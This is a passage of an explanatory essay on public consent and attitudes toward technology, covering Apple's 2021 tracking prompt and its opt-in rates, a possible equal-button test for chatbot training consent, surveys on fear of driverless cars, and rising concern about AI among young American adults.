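Apple ran something close to the one-click test in April 2021. Until then, iPhone apps could track users across other companies' apps unless users found a setting and changed it. Apple then required apps to show a box with two buttons, one to allow this tracking and one to refuse it, before they could track anyone.

Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, examined billions of advertisements shown in 19 countries. In the United States, the share of advertising on Apple devices that companies could link to a trackable user fell from 73% to 18%. They estimated that this drop cost app publishers 21% of their advertising revenue from Apple users, which helps explain why companies prefer opt-out.

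The 18% is not the share of people who said yes. It comes from multiplying four shares:

trackable share = adults × have not blocked all requests × app asks × user agrees

An app that never shows the permission box lowers the agreement rate even though no one has refused. The analytics firm Flurry measured users' answers more directly. TechRadar's *Barely any iPhone users have agreed to app tracking in iOS 14.5* reports that two weeks after the change, about 13% of users worldwide and about 5% in the United States were agreeing. These figures probably exaggerate the refusals. *App Tracking Transparency Opt-In Rate* (Balasubramanian) explains that Flurry counted each person once per app and treated people who had blocked all requests as refusing. One person who had blocked all requests and had 30 apps could therefore add 30 refusals.

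Before the change, 59% of American iPhone and iPad users in a survey said they would allow tracking that apps needed to "deliver relevant content", according to eMarketer's *New data suggests iOS users are opting in to tracking much less*. This is the reverse of the privacy paradox, since people were more willing to share their data in the survey than on their phones. The wording probably explains much of the difference, because the survey mentioned a benefit while Apple's prompt asked for permission to "track".

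*ATT vs. Personalized Ads* (Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested how wording affects consent. It showed 11,000 American and British iPhone users either the tracking prompt Apple requires other companies to use or the friendlier one Apple uses for its own advertising, and asked what they would choose. Only 13% would agree to the first and 25% to the second, so three-quarters would refuse even the friendlier wording. The first prompt also made people about nine percentage points more likely to believe, wrongly, that agreeing would reveal their location. The choices were hypothetical, and two of the researchers work for Meta, which lost advertising income because of Apple's requirement.

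The 73% was weak evidence before 2021 that iPhone owners accepted tracking. Most of that apparent acceptance disappeared once they could refuse with one tap, and they kept their phones and apps. Fewer people refuse when companies make it harder. Kraft and colleagues cite an experiment with 40 Americans in which 55% agreed to website cookies overall, but 77% agreed when the banner had no button for refusing immediately.

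The same test for chatbots would show users two equal buttons, one to allow training on their chats and one to refuse, with neither preselected. A low refusal rate would be good evidence that users accept the practice. If many refused but kept chatting, that would suggest they like the product but dislike its use of their chats for training. No large developer seems to have published the refusal rate from such a test. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up came close to this design, but its toggle was set to allow training by default. Refusals might be less common than they were for tracking on Apple's devices, because training can improve a chatbot that users like, whereas tracking mostly helps advertisers.

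Another possible test is whether people switch to a rival with better terms. Until September 2025, Claude's terms were better than ChatGPT's for anyone who disliked training by default, yet far more people still use ChatGPT. Perhaps most of them don't care enough to switch. But DuckDuckGo's survey found that many people don't know about the default, so they can't take it into account when choosing a company. The surge in deletions of ChatGPT during its Pentagon controversy and the million opt-outs in a month from England's health data plan suggest that more people act when they learn from the news what to refuse and how.

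### Whether experience reduces fear

Developers may hope that familiarity will soften opposition to AI, as the birth of healthy children seems to have strengthened support for in vitro fertilisation. Driverless taxis are a good place to look for this effect because driving is a visible and dangerous task, and Waymo and other companies now run them in several American cities.

The motoring organisation AAA has surveyed American drivers about self-driving cars for years. In early 2017, 78% were afraid to ride in one. That fell to 63% by December, then rose after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018 (Korosec, 2018, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*). It was still above 70% in 2019 (Automotive Fleet, *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles*). By 2025, 61% were afraid, 26% were unsure and 13% would trust the car (KQAK, *AAA: Drivers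 Still Wary of Self-Driving Cars*). Trust was up from 9% a year earlier but below the 15% recorded in 2022 (Kelley Blue Book, *Survey: 13% Would Trust a Self-Driving Car*). The survey had 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 points, so changes this small may be due to chance.

AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) uses a yearly probability sample of drivers who know at least a little about vehicle automation. Between 2019 and 2025, as robotaxi services spread, these drivers became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis and private cars. They also grew more comfortable with automated trains and trusted driver-assistance systems more, so they had not turned against automation in general.

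People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with riding in one than people who haven't. In *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, Bishop (2026) reports that 40% of riders would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of everyone else. In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala describe their survey of 8,567 adults, which found that 72% of past riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of other people.

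The rides may not have caused this difference. In a group of 100 adults matching Pew's figures, five would have ridden in a driverless car, and two of those five would be very comfortable with it. About five of the other 95 would also be very comfortable. If no ride had changed anyone's mind, these figures would mean only that two of the seven people who were already very comfortable had taken a ride, as had three of the other 93. That is quite plausible, since people who are already comfortable are the most likely to book a ride. To measure the effect of experience, researchers would have to question the same people before and after their first ride.

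Comparing cities with and without Waymo would also help, because residents see the cars whether or not they choose to ride, but neither survey gives results by city. Batur and Pendyala found the most riders in the West, where the services are concentrated, but Bishop found widespread discomfort in every region. So if living near Waymo's cars has made people more comfortable with them, the effect has been too small or too local to change opinion across a region.

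Experience with AI also seems to affect people's trust in it more than their desire for oversight. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, past riders were about three times as likely as others to say AI-powered transport is more reliable. But they were just as likely to want a way to take manual control and a community say in how transport uses AI. About three-quarters of all respondents wanted each. A company that waits for customers to get used to its product may win their trust and still face the same demand for oversight.

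### Young adults

Using AI does not appear to reliably reduce concern about it. Americans under 30 are the age group most likely to use chatbots, and 31% use them daily, according to *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Yet *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) found that 55% of this age group were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 42% in 2023. The table compares changes in use since 2024 with changes in opinion.

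| Age | Use chatbots, 2024 → 2026 (%) | More concerned than excited, 2024 → 2026 (%) | Expect AI to reduce jobs, 2024 → 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55 → 66 | 39 → 55 | 61 → 73 |
| 30–49 | 41 → 61 | 47 → 51 | 66 → 74 |
| 50–64 | 25 → 42 | 56 → 47 | 69 → 72 |
| 65 and over | 12 → 23 | 59 → 59 | 58 → 63 |

Use rose in every age group, but concern did not consistently rise or fall with it. People aged 50 to 64 took up chatbots quickly and became less concerned. Use grew by 11 points among both the youngest and the oldest adults, but concern rose by 16 points in one of these groups and did not rise in the other.

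Expectations about jobs match the pattern better. Fear of job losses grew most among the youngest group and least among those aged 50 to 64, and the four age groups fall in the same order for growth in concern about AI. Four groups are too few to prove a connection, and Pew did not ask the same people each time. But job fears are a plausible explanation, because people under 30 have most of their careers ahead of them.

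Using chatbots has also made some young people doubt AI. Among adults under 30, 25% said chatbots helped their creativity and 20% said they hurt it, a much smaller gap than in any older group. Nearly half (48%) expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, and 14% expected it to benefit it.

Fear about jobs may even increase use. A graduate who thinks employers will replace people with AI has a strong reason to get good at using it, since applicants who refuse to use it may be the first to lose out. Among employed adults under 30, 41% use chatbots for work. Pew did not ask them why, and a developer could not tell from usage figures which of them use chatbots out of worry and which are pleased with the product.
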